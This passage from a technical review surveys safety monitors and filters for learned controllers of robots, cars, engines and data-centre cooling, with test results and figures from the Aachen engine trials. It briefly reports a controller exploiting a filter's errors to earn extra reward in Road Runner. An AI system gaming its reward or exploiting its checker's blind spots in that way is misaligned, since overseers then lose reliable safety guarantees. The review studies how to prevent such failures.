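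The monitor rounds these estimates into bands and groups states that fall in the same bands. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, uses the list of groups the run has visited so far to estimate the probability that the run will end in a violation. Its training data contained 2,200 to 4,000 runs per task, of which 215 to 279 were unsafe.

The team tested it on 1,000 new runs of each of three tasks. In the first, a cart balances a pole and must not leave its track. In the second, an underpowered car rocks back and forth in a valley to build up speed, and must not roll over the left edge. In the third, a car drives on a three-lane highway and must not hit anyone.

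| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104 steps |
| Car in a valley | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74 steps |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3 steps |

The perfect scores come from very simple machines. Four numbers describe the cart and pole completely, and two describe the car in the valley. Even there, a monitor with a true miss rate of about 3% could get all 99 predictions right. The highway task is harder, with 15 numbers and a limited view of the traffic. In that task, the monitor missed about a third of the collisions, more than half of its alarms were false, and the shortest warning was one step.

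Changing the alarm rule helped with the cart but hardly at all on the highway. The table uses a cautious rule, which raises an alarm when the upper end of a confidence interval around the trees' average passes 50%. Requiring the lower end to pass 50% instead cut the cart's false alarms from 11 to none, but shortened the average warning from 104 steps to 83. On the highway, the same change removed only 8 of the 46 false alarms. Zolfagharian and colleagues also tried counting how often each run had visited each group. This made the highway predictions more accurate late in a run, but raised false alarms under the cautious rule to 67.

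The monitor never intervened in these tests because the team let every run finish to see whether its prediction was right. The results therefore don't show how many collisions a fallback controller could have prevented. The prediction also applies to the run as a whole, so it could justify handing control to a fallback controller but doesn't identify which command to reject.

The monitor reads the controller's own estimates so that it can be small and work with any type of sensor. This also creates a common-cause failure. If the controller assigns the same values to a safe state and a dangerous one, the monitor puts them in the same group and can't tell them apart. Retraining the controller also changes its estimates, so the monitor would probably need retraining each time. When a run reached a group missing from the training records, the team had the monitor ignore it. They mention stopping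 the machine instead, which would be more prudent where stopping is safe.

### Earlier warnings on a walking robot

The receding-horizon safety critic of Ju and colleagues intervenes. They trained a simulated four-legged robot on flat ground and tested it on flat and uneven ground, with sudden pushes or with large random errors in its commands. They compared a controller with no filter, one with a learned barrier function that looks one step ahead, and one with their own critic.

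Without a filter, the robot's success rate collapsed even when command errors were rare. Both filters kept it much higher, and the new critic did best. Pushes caused a more gradual decline, and the controllers ranked in the same order. The ranking doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the critic itself, because the team also trained the controller specifically to work with it.

One experiment compared a learned critic's predictions with those of SafeFall, an existing model that predicts falls so that a humanoid robot can fall with less damage. On flat ground, the critic missed 8% of the unsafe runs, while SafeFall missed 17%. But the critic also wrongly flagged 7% of the safe runs, compared with 2% for SafeFall. It gave an average of 30 steps of warning, or 0.6 seconds, while SafeFall gave 12 steps. On uneven ground, which was not included in its training, the critic missed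 18% of the unsafe runs.

In the same comparison, the critic's overall accuracy on flat ground is only 62%, which is hard to reconcile with error rates of 7% and 8%. The absolute numbers therefore need some caution, and the difference between the two predictors is more informative than either one's score.

The best warning window was 25 steps, or half a second. A one-step window made the filter react too late to strong disturbances, and a 50-step window sometimes restricted the robot so much that it succeeded less often. On uneven ground with strong pushes, the version of the filter that relies on a model of the next step predicted a sharp drop in safety that didn't happen, and corrected commands unnecessarily. The version that learns each command's effect directly coped better with pushes but worse with frequent command errors.

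The walking robot is the machine in these tests most similar to the Aachen engine. It needs a new command every 20 milliseconds, its commands can take any value in a range, and problems develop over several steps. But a fall in a simulator is obvious and does no damage, whereas a harmful combustion may cause damage that nobody notices until much later.

### Avoiding the first failure

A safety critic that starts with no records has to see failures before it can predict them. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* that this rules out tasks where even the first failure is unacceptable, such as choosing drug doses for a new patient. They also argue that existing safe-learning methods either don't ensure safety during training or need a lot of computation to check each command.

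Their alternative starts with a safe controller that uses an approximate model of the patient, built from other patients' records. At each step, this controller predicts what several future doses would do and picks a sequence that stays within the safety limits. A second controller learns by reinforcement learning. The patient receives a weighted average of the two commands:

*a* = *β*(*s*)*a*<sub>safe</sub> + (1 − *β*(*s*))*a*<sub>learned</sub>

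The weight *β* depends on the state *s* and starts close to 1 in every state. If the safe controller proposes 10 units, the learned one proposes 20 and *β* is 0.95, the patient receives 10.5 units. Training can lower *β* in frequently visited states as the learned controller improves, but *β* changes little in rarely visited states, so the safe controller stays dominant there. Tian and colleagues report that the method remained safe throughout training in simulation, even when the parameters of the approximate model were more than 60% off, and that it eventually performed about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning.

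A wrong parameter is a less serious problem than having no usable model, as was the case with the Aachen engine. Averaging two controllers' commands is also safe only if every command between them is safe. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging their commands steers straight into it.

The protection is also temporary. Training sets *β* to whatever value earns the most reward, and the proof that the method reaches the best possible controller requires *β* to fall to zero, at which point the safe controller has no influence. The method therefore protects a machine while its controller learns, but it doesn't replace a veto that stays in place after training.

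### When the controller improves and the monitor stays the same

All these tests paired a checker with one controller or one course of training. In practice, engineers keep retraining the controller, and they may assume that a checker that stopped 76% of the old controller's accidents will stop the same share of the new one's. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested this assumption on a simulated car.

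The primary controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to drive through a town. The team saved five versions at successive stages of training. The monitor was an ordinary program, not a learned model, and it stayed the same throughout. It used a LiDAR, a laser scanner that the controller didn't have, to measure the distance and relative speed of objects ahead. The monitor triggered the emergency brake if the car was too close to an object to stop in time.

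Each controller drove the same 2,400 scenarios. These combined 150 starting points with four levels of traffic and four random variations. The default traffic level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the others doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. The test had two passes:

1. The controller drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived, and the simulator recorded every command.
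2. The simulator replayed the same trip with the monitor switched on. The monitor could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. If braking avoided the crash, the monitor got credit for preventing it.

The team restricted braking to the last two seconds because a false alarm before then would have slowed the car and altered the rest of the trip, which might have prevented the hazard they wanted to test. Two seconds is enough to detect an obstacle and stop from the car's top speed of 50 kilometres per hour.

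In the default traffic, the results were:

| Stage of training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Coverage | 76% | 76% | 69% | 72% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.228 | 0.120 | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.125 |

Between the second and fifth stages, the controller's own crash rate fell by 42%, yet the car with the monitor crashed slightly more often than before. The monitor's coverage fell from 76% to 57%, so the share of crashes it failed to prevent rose from 24% to 43%. To offset that rise, the controller would have needed to cut its own crashes by 44%.

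The crashes in these figures can be split into those the monitor could prevent and those it couldn't. With extra training, the preventable ones fell from 0.38 to 0.17 per kilometre, while the others rose from 0.120 to 0.125. The extra training therefore removed only crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway. For example, the controller may have learned to stop for a stationary car, which a braking-distance rule handles easily, while still hitting pedestrians who stepped out at the last moment.

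The increase was larger in heavier traffic. With twice as many vehicles, the fifth controller alone crashed 26% less often than the second, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often. Averaged over the four traffic levels, crashes with the monitor rose from 0.154 per kilometre for the second controller to 0.174 for the fifth. Predicting the fifth controller's rate from coverage measured on the second would have given 0.107, which is 39% too low.

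More training didn't always make things worse. Between the first and second stages, coverage in the default traffic didn't change, and crashes with the monitor fell by almost half. With the monitor, the fifth controller was also much safer than the first. At every stage, the car was safer with the monitor than without it.

Terrosi and colleagues say their result proves that the effect can happen but doesn't show how common it is. Even their best controller crashed about once every three and a half kilometres on its own, so it was far from a finished product. They followed a single controller through training and recommend repeating the training many times to find out how often coverage falls. The differences in the default traffic are small enough that chance could explain them, though the fifth controller did worse than the second at all four traffic levels.

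The method also makes the monitor look better than it is, because the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause one. With the fifth controller in the default traffic, the monitor raised a false alarm in about 6 of every 1,000 frames, or about once every 17 seconds at ten frames per second. Some of these alerts may have been reasonable early warnings, since the team counted every alert before the last two seconds as false. But a real car that braked this often would risk being hit from behind.

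The effect doesn't depend on the monitor's design, so it can also happen with a learned veto. It requires only a checker that handles some hazards better than others and a controller whose training removes the easy ones first. A separate sensor wasn't enough to prevent it. A veto model may be more vulnerable than a braking rule because it has learned from earlier controllers' failures, and a better controller's remaining failures may look different. But engineers can retrain a veto model on new failures. Srinivasan and colleagues found that their critic seemed to estimate risk better when it trained on recent runs.

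A coverage figure applies only to the controller and checker that were tested together. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must test the complete system again after every change to the learned controller. This is much more work than testing the two parts separately, because as the combined system gets safer, it takes longer to produce enough accidents to measure.

### When training behind a filter costs nothing

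The driving controller was trained without its monitor, which was added only for the tests. The alternative is to keep the filter in place while the controller learns, as Siemens proposes in its patent application. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions a controller trained this way can still find the best way to run the machine, despite critics' worry that the filter will prevent it.

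Their proof uses the largest set of safe states in which some controller could keep the machine forever, whatever the random disturbances. A command is safe if every state it might lead to is still in that set. Let *φ*(*s*, *a*) be the command that the filter sends when the machine is in state *s* and the controller proposes *a*. The filter is perfect if it meets two conditions in every state in the set:

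- *φ*(*s*, *a*) is safe, whatever the controller proposes.
- *φ*(*s*, *a*) = *a* whenever *a* is already safe.

The first condition rules out missed hazards, and the second rules out false rejections. The theorem also requires every run to start inside the set. The machine, the rewards and the filter must not change over time, and the rewards must have an upper and a lower limit. The learning method must find the best controller for ordinary problems of this kind, and the same filter must stay in place after training.

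The idea behind the result is to treat the filter as part of the machine, so the controller learns to run a machine on which every command is safe. The best safe controller would never trigger the filter, so its behaviour is still available to the learner. The learner can't do better by breaking the rules, because the filter makes every executed command safe. The best reward with the filter is therefore the same as the best safe reward without it. If training with the filter gets within some small amount *ε* of the best reward, the filtered controller is also within *ε* of the best that any safe controller could achieve.

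A learned veto with a known error rate fails at least one of the two conditions. False rejections can block the best commands, which may explain the cautious performance on Srinivasan and colleagues' cube task. Missed hazards remove the guarantee of safety. Wear changes the machine and retraining changes the veto model, which violates the assumption that both stay fixed. Combustion in an HCCI engine is also partly random. If every available command carries even a tiny chance of a damaging cycle, no state is safe forever, and the theorem doesn't apply.

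Oh and colleagues also tested less perfect filters on a simulated car. In one task, it had to reach a goal without hitting any of four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the other, it had to drive fast around a circle without crossing a square wall around it. They compared two filters, each trained five times from different random starting points:

- One filter used a learned estimate of how safe the car was, so it resembles a veto model.
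- The other simulated the proposed command followed by the fallback controller, and accepted the command only if the car could still come to a stop safely.

The simulating filter allowed no violations on either task. The learned filter allowed some, but fewer than either method without a filter. One was ordinary reinforcement learning in which a violation ended the run, and the other was designed to keep the average level of violations within a set limit.

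Neither filter reduced the controller's final performance. On the goal task, controllers trained with either filter matched ordinary reinforcement learning. On the circle task, the controller with the learned filter also matched it, while the one with the simulating filter performed better and learned much faster. This is probably because driving faster around the circle earns more reward but takes the car closer to the wall, so without a filter much of the training ends in collisions. The goal task often has a clear route, so the filter had fewer collisions to prevent.

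The perfect safety record depended on two advantages that an engine lacks. A stopped car is known to be safe, and the filter could simulate the car exactly because the car was itself a simulation. The learned filter's record is more relevant to industry, but its violation counts cover only the controller's training, not the filter's earlier training in the simulator.

### Relying on the filter and exploiting its errors

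The theorem applies to the controller and filter together, and doesn't guarantee that the controller would be safe alone. Suppose a controller proposes 12 milligrams of fuel and the filter reduces this to a safe 10. The controller receives the same reward as if it had proposed 10, so the reward doesn't train it to stop proposing 12. This probably explains why Phan and colleagues' pendulum controllers didn't learn from replacement commands alone.

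Relying on a filter in this way is dangerous if the veto model sometimes misses its deadline, or if engineers switch it off after too many false rejections. Two of the simulated designs therefore train the controller to need less correction. Srinivasan and colleagues add a training term that favours commands with low risk scores. Ju and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the controller's command and the filtered one. They note that smaller corrections have another benefit, because their filter calculates them more accurately than large ones.

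A controller that learns to imitate a veto model's corrections also learns its mistakes. If the veto model wrongly reduces the fuel in some state, the controller will start proposing too little fuel there. The veto model will then reject fewer proposals, and engineers may mistake this for an improvement. To check, they can run the controller in a simulator with and without the veto model and compare its performance and failures.

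A controller can also learn to exploit commands that the filter wrongly accepts, as one of Saunders and colleagues' controllers did in Road Runner, where dying could earn extra points. Whether this happens probably depends on how heavily the reward penalizes accidents that the filter fails to prevent. If the penalty is large, training behind the filter could even reverse the effect seen in the driving study, because the controller would experience only the crashes that the filter missed and would learn to avoid them.

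Penalising the controller for every alert might have the opposite effect, because it would learn to avoid the situations that the monitor recognises, and a growing share of its remaining accidents would be ones that the monitor can't detect. Terrosi and colleagues raise this possibility as a question for future experiments. Penalising accidents instead avoids the problem, but the controller can learn from that penalty only by having accidents, so most of the training for an industrial machine would have to take place in a simulator or on a test bench.

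## Tests on real engines and fuel injection

On a laboratory test bench, a brake absorbs an engine's power while sensors record every combustion. Engineers can try a learned controller on real combustion there while risking only one engine. Bedei and colleagues call such trials "exceedingly rare". Their own study at RWTH Aachen, revised in February 2026, comes closest to a learned veto because its safety monitor learned its limits from the engine and could change any command.

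### Why one command can damage the engine

In an ordinary petrol engine, a spark lights the mixture at one point and the flame takes time to cross the cylinder, so the pressure rises fairly gradually. In an HCCI engine, much of the mixture ignites at almost the same moment. If there is too much fuel or the mixture ignites too early, the pressure jumps, which can break mechanical parts. The Aachen team set a limit on the pressure rise of 5 bar per degree of crank rotation. At 1,500 revolutions per minute, one degree lasts about a ninth of a millisecond.

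The opposite danger is a misfire, which doesn't damage the engine directly but can stop it if it happens repeatedly. The team therefore also treated a cycle as out of bounds if its load fell more than 0.3 bar below the target. Engineers express this load in bar, as the average pressure on the piston that would do the same work.

### How the monitor learned its limits

Before the controller started learning, a measurement program ran the engine for 68,000 cycles, about an hour and a half, to look for the limits. The program started from a command known to be safe for the current load and changed it in small steps along a fixed direction. One direction might be more gasoline and less ethanol with the same valve timing. When the program reached a limit, it moved back towards the starting command.

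Because combustion is partly random, a single violation doesn't fix the limit. The program keeps a running average instead:

new limit = (*z* × old limit + current distance)/(*z* + 1)

Here *z* is the number of earlier updates, and distances are from the safe starting command. If three updates have put the limit at 0.60 and the next violation happens at 0.52, the limit moves to 0.58. The program updates the limit separately for each direction and each class of preceding cycle.

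The monitor therefore learned from both safe and unsafe operation. The violations set the limits, and the safe cycles showed how far the engine could go without a violation. But the violations were mild, and the program approached them in small steps, so the monitor had no examples of serious damage to learn from. It stores only a distance and a count for each direction and class, not the individual cycles.

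Labelling was also easier than on most machines. Earlier research had found that, in stable operation, an HCCI cycle depends only on the cycle before it, so the team could attribute a violation to the command that had just run without checking earlier ones. That attribution is less certain after a misfire, when operation is no longer stable.

### How the monitor judges a command

For each proposed command, the monitor does the following:

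1. It rescales the command so that the safe starting command is at 0 and the edges of the allowed range are at 1 and −1.
2. It finds the measured directions closest to the direction of the proposal.
3. It averages their limits, giving more weight to closer directions and to limits with more updates behind them.
4. It adds the tolerance of 0.15 and moves any proposal beyond this total back to the permitted distance.

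Suppose the two directions that count have limits of 0.6 and 0.4, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Their weighted average is 0.55, and the tolerance raises it to 0.70. A proposal at 0.9 is moved back to 0.70, while one at 0.65 passes unchanged even though it is beyond the measured limit.

The calculation is small enough for the engine's deadline, but it doesn't indicate when the monitor's limit is a guess. The weights depend on which of the chosen directions is closest, not on how close it is, so the monitor still returns a limit when the nearest measurement is far away.

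A correction also reduces the controller's reward. With the published constants, the penalty is about 0.07 points for a command 0.1 beyond the permitted distance and about 0.67 for one 0.5 beyond it. The penalty for exceeding the pressure limit itself by 1 bar per degree is about 1.5. The training record keeps the controller's proposed command, so the penalty applies to that command rather than its replacement.

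### Results with the monitor on

Bedei and colleagues found that, for one class of cycle at a load of 3 bar, the monitor was replacing 88.5% of the controller's commands after 2,000 training cycles. The share fell to 53.2% after 12,500 cycles and 12.9% after 27,000.

The fall shows that the controller learned the monitor's limits, but it would have learned wrong limits in the same way. Nobody knows how many of the replaced commands would have done harm. The team has published its measurements in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control Data and Scripts* (2024), so other researchers could estimate this by building the limits from some of the 68,000 measured cycles and counting missed hazards and false rejections in the rest.

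The best evidence that the monitor worked comes from the first 1,000 training cycles, when the controller was still choosing almost at random. Cycles above the pressure limit were much rarer than cycles just below it, and most of the overshoots were small. Weak combustions were more common in this period than later in training, partly because the tolerance let the controller move towards misfire.

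Training converged after about 50,000 cycles, or 1.1 hours of running. Pauses for computation, misfires and occasional valve malfunctions extended the total to about two hours. The trained controller followed the target load with a root mean square error of 0.1374 bar, a measure that gives large errors more weight. A reference controller, a neural network trained on the 68,000 measured cycles, did slightly better at 0.107 bar.

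The reference controller broke the pressure limit in 330 cycles, compared with 19 for the new controller, and its average excess was larger, at 1.18 bar per degree compared with 0.61. But this is little evidence of the monitor's effect, because the controllers themselves differed. The reference controller could not take the pressure limit into account, and it aimed for a fixed combustion timing to improve efficiency. The new controller could delay combustion at high load, and its reward gave it an incentive to do so. To measure the monitor's effect, the team would have had to run the same controller with and without it, and running an untrained controller without the monitor is hard to justify on a real engine.

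### The ethanol trial with the monitor off

In a second trial, the team trained the controller further to raise ethanol's share of the engine's fuel energy from less than a quarter to half. The new commands were outside the range the measurement program had covered, so the team switched the monitor off. For safety, they relied on the controller's earlier training, changed the controller slowly and reduced the random variation in its commands.

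| Training cycles | 0 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in ethanol share (percentage points) | 35 | 21 | 4 |
| Pressure-limit violations | 159 | 64 | 4 |
| Average excess (bar per degree) | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Load error (bar) | 0.139 | 0.224 | 0.237 |
| Thermal efficiency | 30.4% | 30.9% | 32.6% |

The controller nearly reached its ethanol target and broke the pressure limit less often, though it followed the load less accurately. The 159 violations at the start are puzzling because this was supposed to be the controller from the first trial, which had only 19 violations and almost the same load error. Bedei and colleagues don't explain the difference, and until someone does, neither count is a reliable measure of the controller's safety.

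The controller succeeded in the trial, but the monitor could not provide an independent check on the new fuel mixture because it had no measurements for that mixture. Such a check would be most useful when the fuel is new. Extending the monitor's limits would have required another round of deliberate violations. The team suggests learning the limits while the controller trains, but warns that this would change the environment in which the controller is learning.

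### Narrow ranges and small corrections

Other engine researchers have used simpler safeguards, the simplest being to limit the controller to a range of commands too narrow to do harm. *Reinforcement learning applied to dilute combustion control for increased fuel efficiency*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the University of Tennessee, describes a controller for a spark-ignition engine. Diluting the mixture can save fuel, but too much dilution makes combustion vary from cycle to cycle. The controller adjusted the fuel in each cycle to reduce this variation. According to Bedei and colleagues, it ran on a real engine and needed no other safety mechanism, because it controlled one quantity within a narrow range. On the HCCI engine, a range that was safe in every state would leave the controller little to learn.

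*Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning* (Kampmeier, Badalian and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the look-up tables in a diesel engine's control unit. The learned model only adds a small correction to the table's value, which is the target for how much air enters the cylinder. After training, engineers calculate the correction at each point in the table, add it permanently and remove the neural network. The engine then runs on an ordinary table that engineers can inspect beforehand.

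The test used a production control unit connected to a simulated engine. Starting from a deliberately imperfect table, the method came close to the manufacturer's own. Kampmeier and colleagues left stability out of the reward because they thought such small corrections were unlikely to stall the engine. The method loses some precision, and it needs repeated rounds of training if the original table is far from the best one. Where the method works, the vehicle doesn't need a veto model because it isn't running a learned controller.

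Fixed limits are harder to choose when the fuel changes. *Learning-Based Decision Making for Combustion Phasing Control in Multi-Fuel CI Engines* (Sarkar, Patil and colleagues, 2026) studies an engine that runs on fuels with different cetane numbers, a measure of how readily they ignite. The controller sets the injection timing and the power of a glow plug, a heater that helps the fuel ignite. Too much heating with a fuel that ignites readily can raise the pressure fast enough to cause severe damage. Both settings have fixed limits, and neither may change by more than a set amount per cycle.

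One of their designs also lowers the maximum glow-plug power as the cetane number rises, but the limit meant to prevent sudden changes can delay this reduction. For example, if the glow plug is at full power, a new fuel makes anything above 20% unsafe, and the power can fall by only 5 percentage points per cycle, the power would stay too high for 16 cycles.

This ceiling also requires a measured cetane number, which is often unavailable while an engine is running. Sarkar and colleagues prove that if two fuels produce the same current readings but need different commands, no controller that uses only those readings can choose the best command for both. A veto model has the same problem if a command is safe with one fuel and dangerous with the other. Their best controller estimates the cetane number from recent cycles and kept combustion timing within 0.25 degrees of the target on average.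 They tested it on a statistical model fitted to engine data, not on the engine.

### Shields, barriers and penalties

*Shifting Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Toward Training Directly in Transient Real-World Environment* (2021) uses a safety filter called a shield to check a controller's commands, because an untrained controller's commands are almost random. The controller regulates a diesel engine's boost pressure, the pressure at which the turbocharger supplies air. Bedei and colleagues report that the engine was real, but that the controller could choose only from a list of separate commands. In its original form, a shield vetoes unsafe commands using a model of the machine rather than by learning from failures.

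*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Emission Control in Diesel Engines* (Gordon, Norouzi and colleagues, 2022) used a filter in a detailed engine simulator. The filter solves a quadratic program to find the command that meets all the limits and is closest to the controller's proposal. It mattered during training, when large violations were possible, but had no effect on the trained controller, which had learned the limits itself. A filter is still worth keeping on a real engine, where wear can make a once-safe command unsafe.

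Researchers have also applied barrier functions to powertrains, though to prevent collisions rather than to protect the engine. In *Optimal control barrier functions for RL based safe powertrain control*, Hailemichael, Ayalew and Ivanco (2024) simulated a truck whose learned controller chose the gear and the torque at the wheels. A hand-derived barrier function kept the truck at least 2 metres behind the vehicle in front. The truck never crashed in training or testing, and it travelled 7.6% farther per gallon than with a conventional controller. The safety guarantee assumes that the vehicle in front never brakes harder than 2 metres per second squared. Ordinary cars can brake several times as hard, so the barrier would need different parameters in real traffic.

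*Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control* (Garg, Silvas and Willems, 2025) used a vehicle test bench, but to control the thermal system of an electric vehicle rather than an engine. The method combines a barrier function with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty. The Gaussian process is used to estimate where the most useful information is, which sets the direction of the next experiment. The barrier function then makes the steps smaller as the system approaches its limit.

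Let *h* be the distance to the limit. The barrier value is

*B* = −(1/*ζ*) log(*γh*/(1 + *γh*))

where *ζ* (zeta) and *γ* are constants that engineers tune, and the step size is proportional to 1/*B*. If both constants are 1, *B* is about 0.1 at a distance of 10 and 2.4 at a distance of 0.1, so the steps shrink by a factor of about 25. On the test bench, the system's efficiency came within 2% of the true best value while respecting the safety limit.

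The Gaussian process learns which settings are efficient, but engineers supply the safety limit, and the system has to start from a setting known to be safe. Garg and colleagues also assume they can measure the quantity they need to limit. Shrinking steps suit a thermal system that settles before the next experiment, but an HCCI engine can go from a normal combustion to a damaging one without gradual warning.

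Sharma, Winkler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning-based Control for Hydrogen Diesel Dual-Fuel Engines*, recorded 85,000 cycles from an engine that burns both fuels and trained a neural network to imitate it. They trained controllers on this simulated engine, with large penalties for breaking limits on pressure rise and emissions, then ran them on the real one. The controller needed only a millisecond per command. Despite the word "safe" in the title, they describe no separate component that would have stopped a bad command, so errors in the simulation could have led directly to unsafe commands.

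### A learned engine model as the checker

In *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control for Adaptive Control*, Bedei, Winkler and colleagues (2025) put a learned model between a reinforcement-learning controller and a hydrogen-diesel engine. The reinforcement-learning controller adjusts the target load for a second controller instead of commanding the injectors itself. The second controller uses a neural network to predict the engine's response, and searches for the best injection settings that keep the predicted pressure rise and other quantities within limits.

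The team reduced the diesel fuel pressure from 1,000 bar, the value in the network's training data, to 800 bar to imitate an ageing injector. The injectors then delivered less fuel than the network predicted, and the load fell short of the target. Without reinforcement learning, the load error was 0.57 bar. After 112,000 training cycles, the reinforcement-learning controller had learned to request more load than the target, which reduced the error to 0.44 bar. In two stretches of the test, it raised its request further without effect because the second controller had already reached its injection limits.

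One part thus adapted to the change while the other kept the original limits, which the team warns may no longer be accurate. In this test, the error was probably on the safe side, since the injectors delivered less fuel than expected. If a worn injector delivered too much, the network could underestimate the pressure rise and accept a dangerous command. The checker would then need new training data from an engine that had become less predictable.

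Of the published trials described here, only the Aachen HCCI trial clearly used a learned monitor to correct a learned controller's commands on a running engine. The hydrogen-diesel hybrid is similar, but its learned model helps choose the commands instead of checking them after they are chosen.

| Study | What kept commands safe | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Bedei and colleagues (HCCI) | Limits learned from measured cycles | Real engine |
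| Bedei and colleagues (hydrogen-diesel) | Predictive controller with a learned engine model | Real engine |
| *Shifting Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Toward Training Directly in Transient Real-World Environment* | Shield | Real engine |
| *Reinforcement learning applied to dilute combustion control for increased fuel efficiency* | Narrow range of commands | Real engine |
| Sharma and colleagues | Penalties during training | Real engine |
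| Garg and colleagues | Barrier function that limits step size | Vehicle thermal system |
| Kampmeier and colleagues | Small corrections to a table | Real control unit, simulated engine |
| Gordon and colleagues | Quadratic-program filter | Simulator |
| Hailemichael and colleagues | Hand-derived barrier function | Simulator |
| Sarkar and colleagues | Fixed limits on commands and their changes | Statistical engine model |

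### What a test bench can and cannot show

Running a checker on an engine test bench exposes it to real physics, including effects missing from the simulator. In the Aachen trial, combustion varied randomly, commands arrived late and valves sometimes malfunctioned. The trial also showed that a learned controller and its monitor could run within one 80-millisecond engine cycle.

Engineers normally calculate the load from the pressure over the whole power stroke, but waiting that long would miss the deadline for preparing the next command. The Aachen electronics instead stop measuring at 50 degrees of crank rotation after the top of the stroke and estimate the rest, assuming that no more fuel burns. This assumption is reasonable for a normal cycle but less so for one that burns late, so the controller receives a wrong load in abnormal cycles, when an accurate reading matters most. A simulation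 without the deadline would not have included this error.

A bench test of this length is too short to show that damaging cycles are very rare. Even if none of the 50,000 cycles before convergence did any damage, the true rate of damaging cycles could be as high as one in 16,700 at 95% confidence, assuming that the cycles are independent. At 1,500 revolutions per minute, that is one every 22 minutes, though the real rate is probably far lower. The ethanol trial added running time but no evidence about the monitor, because the monitor was off.

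Conditions on a test bench are also steadier than in service. The Aachen team kept the coolant at 90°C, the oil at 105°C and the incoming air at 50°C. An engine in service has to start cold, run on hot days and burn fuel from different suppliers. Any of these can make the mixture ignite earlier or later, which changes the limit for a safe command.

The limits also came from a single engine. Another engine of the same design may have a slightly different compression ratio or injectors that deliver more fuel. Repeating the 68,000-cycle measurement would mean running each engine for about an hour and a half, which might be acceptable for a large generator but not for thousands of cars. It would also mean deliberately pushing each engine past its limits, and doing so again as the engine wore.

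Engineers can imitate some kinds of wear, as the hydrogen-diesel team did by reducing the fuel pressure. But years of use change injectors, valves, bearings and sensors together, and lowering one pressure doesn't reproduce that. Engineers can also stage rare faults by disconnecting a sensor or making a valve stick. Neither Aachen study tested its checker with staged faults. Such tests would be a useful next step, although they would cover only the faults engineers thought to stage.

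## Cooling systems, buildings and plants in operation

The Aachen engine's main trial lasted about two hours. Other learned controllers have run cooling systems and chemical plants for weeks or months, through changes in weather, repairs and sensor drift. These deployments show the safeguards engineers put between a learned controller and equipment that people depend on, although most of the published figures come from the companies involved.

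### Why a slow process is easier to protect

Heat builds up slowly in a large building, so its cooling system needs a new command only every few minutes. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a controller that sends a command every five minutes and has up to a minute to choose it, compared with about 13 milliseconds for the Aachen electronics. A computer can evaluate 100,000 possible commands in a minute, so rejecting one matters little, because the controller can send the next best.

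A missed hazard also does less harm. Suppose a bad command makes a server room warm by 0.2°C a minute, and the room starts 3°C below its limit. The staff then have 15 minutes to notice, and the controller sends three more commands in that time. The controller that ran the building before is usually still installed, so it can serve as the fallback.

Slow processes also have disadvantages. One command every five minutes gives 288 training examples a day. The Aachen engine produces that many in 23 seconds. Some commands also take hours to show their full effect. In the buildings that Luo and colleagues worked on, the chillers (machines that cool water) were not supposed to switch on and off more than once every two hours, so before switching one off, the controller had to determine whether the others could provide enough cooling for the next two hours. The neural networks predicted only 15 minutes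 ahead, so the team wrote rules for this decision.

### Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff, who decided whether to use them. According to MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers*, neural networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to keep the recommendations within operating limits. DeepMind announced a 40% reduction in the energy used for cooling. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers later criticised this claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

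The staff found it laborious to carry out the recommendations. In August 2018, as MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported, Google let the system control the cooling of several data centres directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe how a command reaches the equipment:

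1. Every five minutes, neural networks receive readings from thousands of sensors and predict the energy use and temperature that would follow each possible command.
2. The system drops any command that it isn't confident about.
3. It checks the best remaining command against limits that the operators have set.
4. The command goes to the data centre, where the local control system checks it again, using its own limits.

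If the system breaks a limit anyway, it automatically falls back to a neutral state. Operators can also switch it off at any time and return to the site's conventional rules.

The confidence estimate is learned, but the last two checks each compare the command with a list of limits. Having two lists helps if a software fault corrupts the command on its way to the data centre, but less so if the people who wrote them overlooked the same danger.

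Gamble and Gao report that the energy saving, compared with past operation, grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. They deliberately kept the system within a narrow range of settings, even though this reduced the saving. They don't report how many commands each check rejected or how often the conventional rules took over, so the energy figures don't show how well the checks worked.

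Reviewers disagree about whether this controller used reinforcement learning, though the label makes no difference to how the checks work. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes it as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't classify it that way without a public primary source that rules out predictive control. Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, describe their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to Google's.

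### A learned filter in two commercial sites

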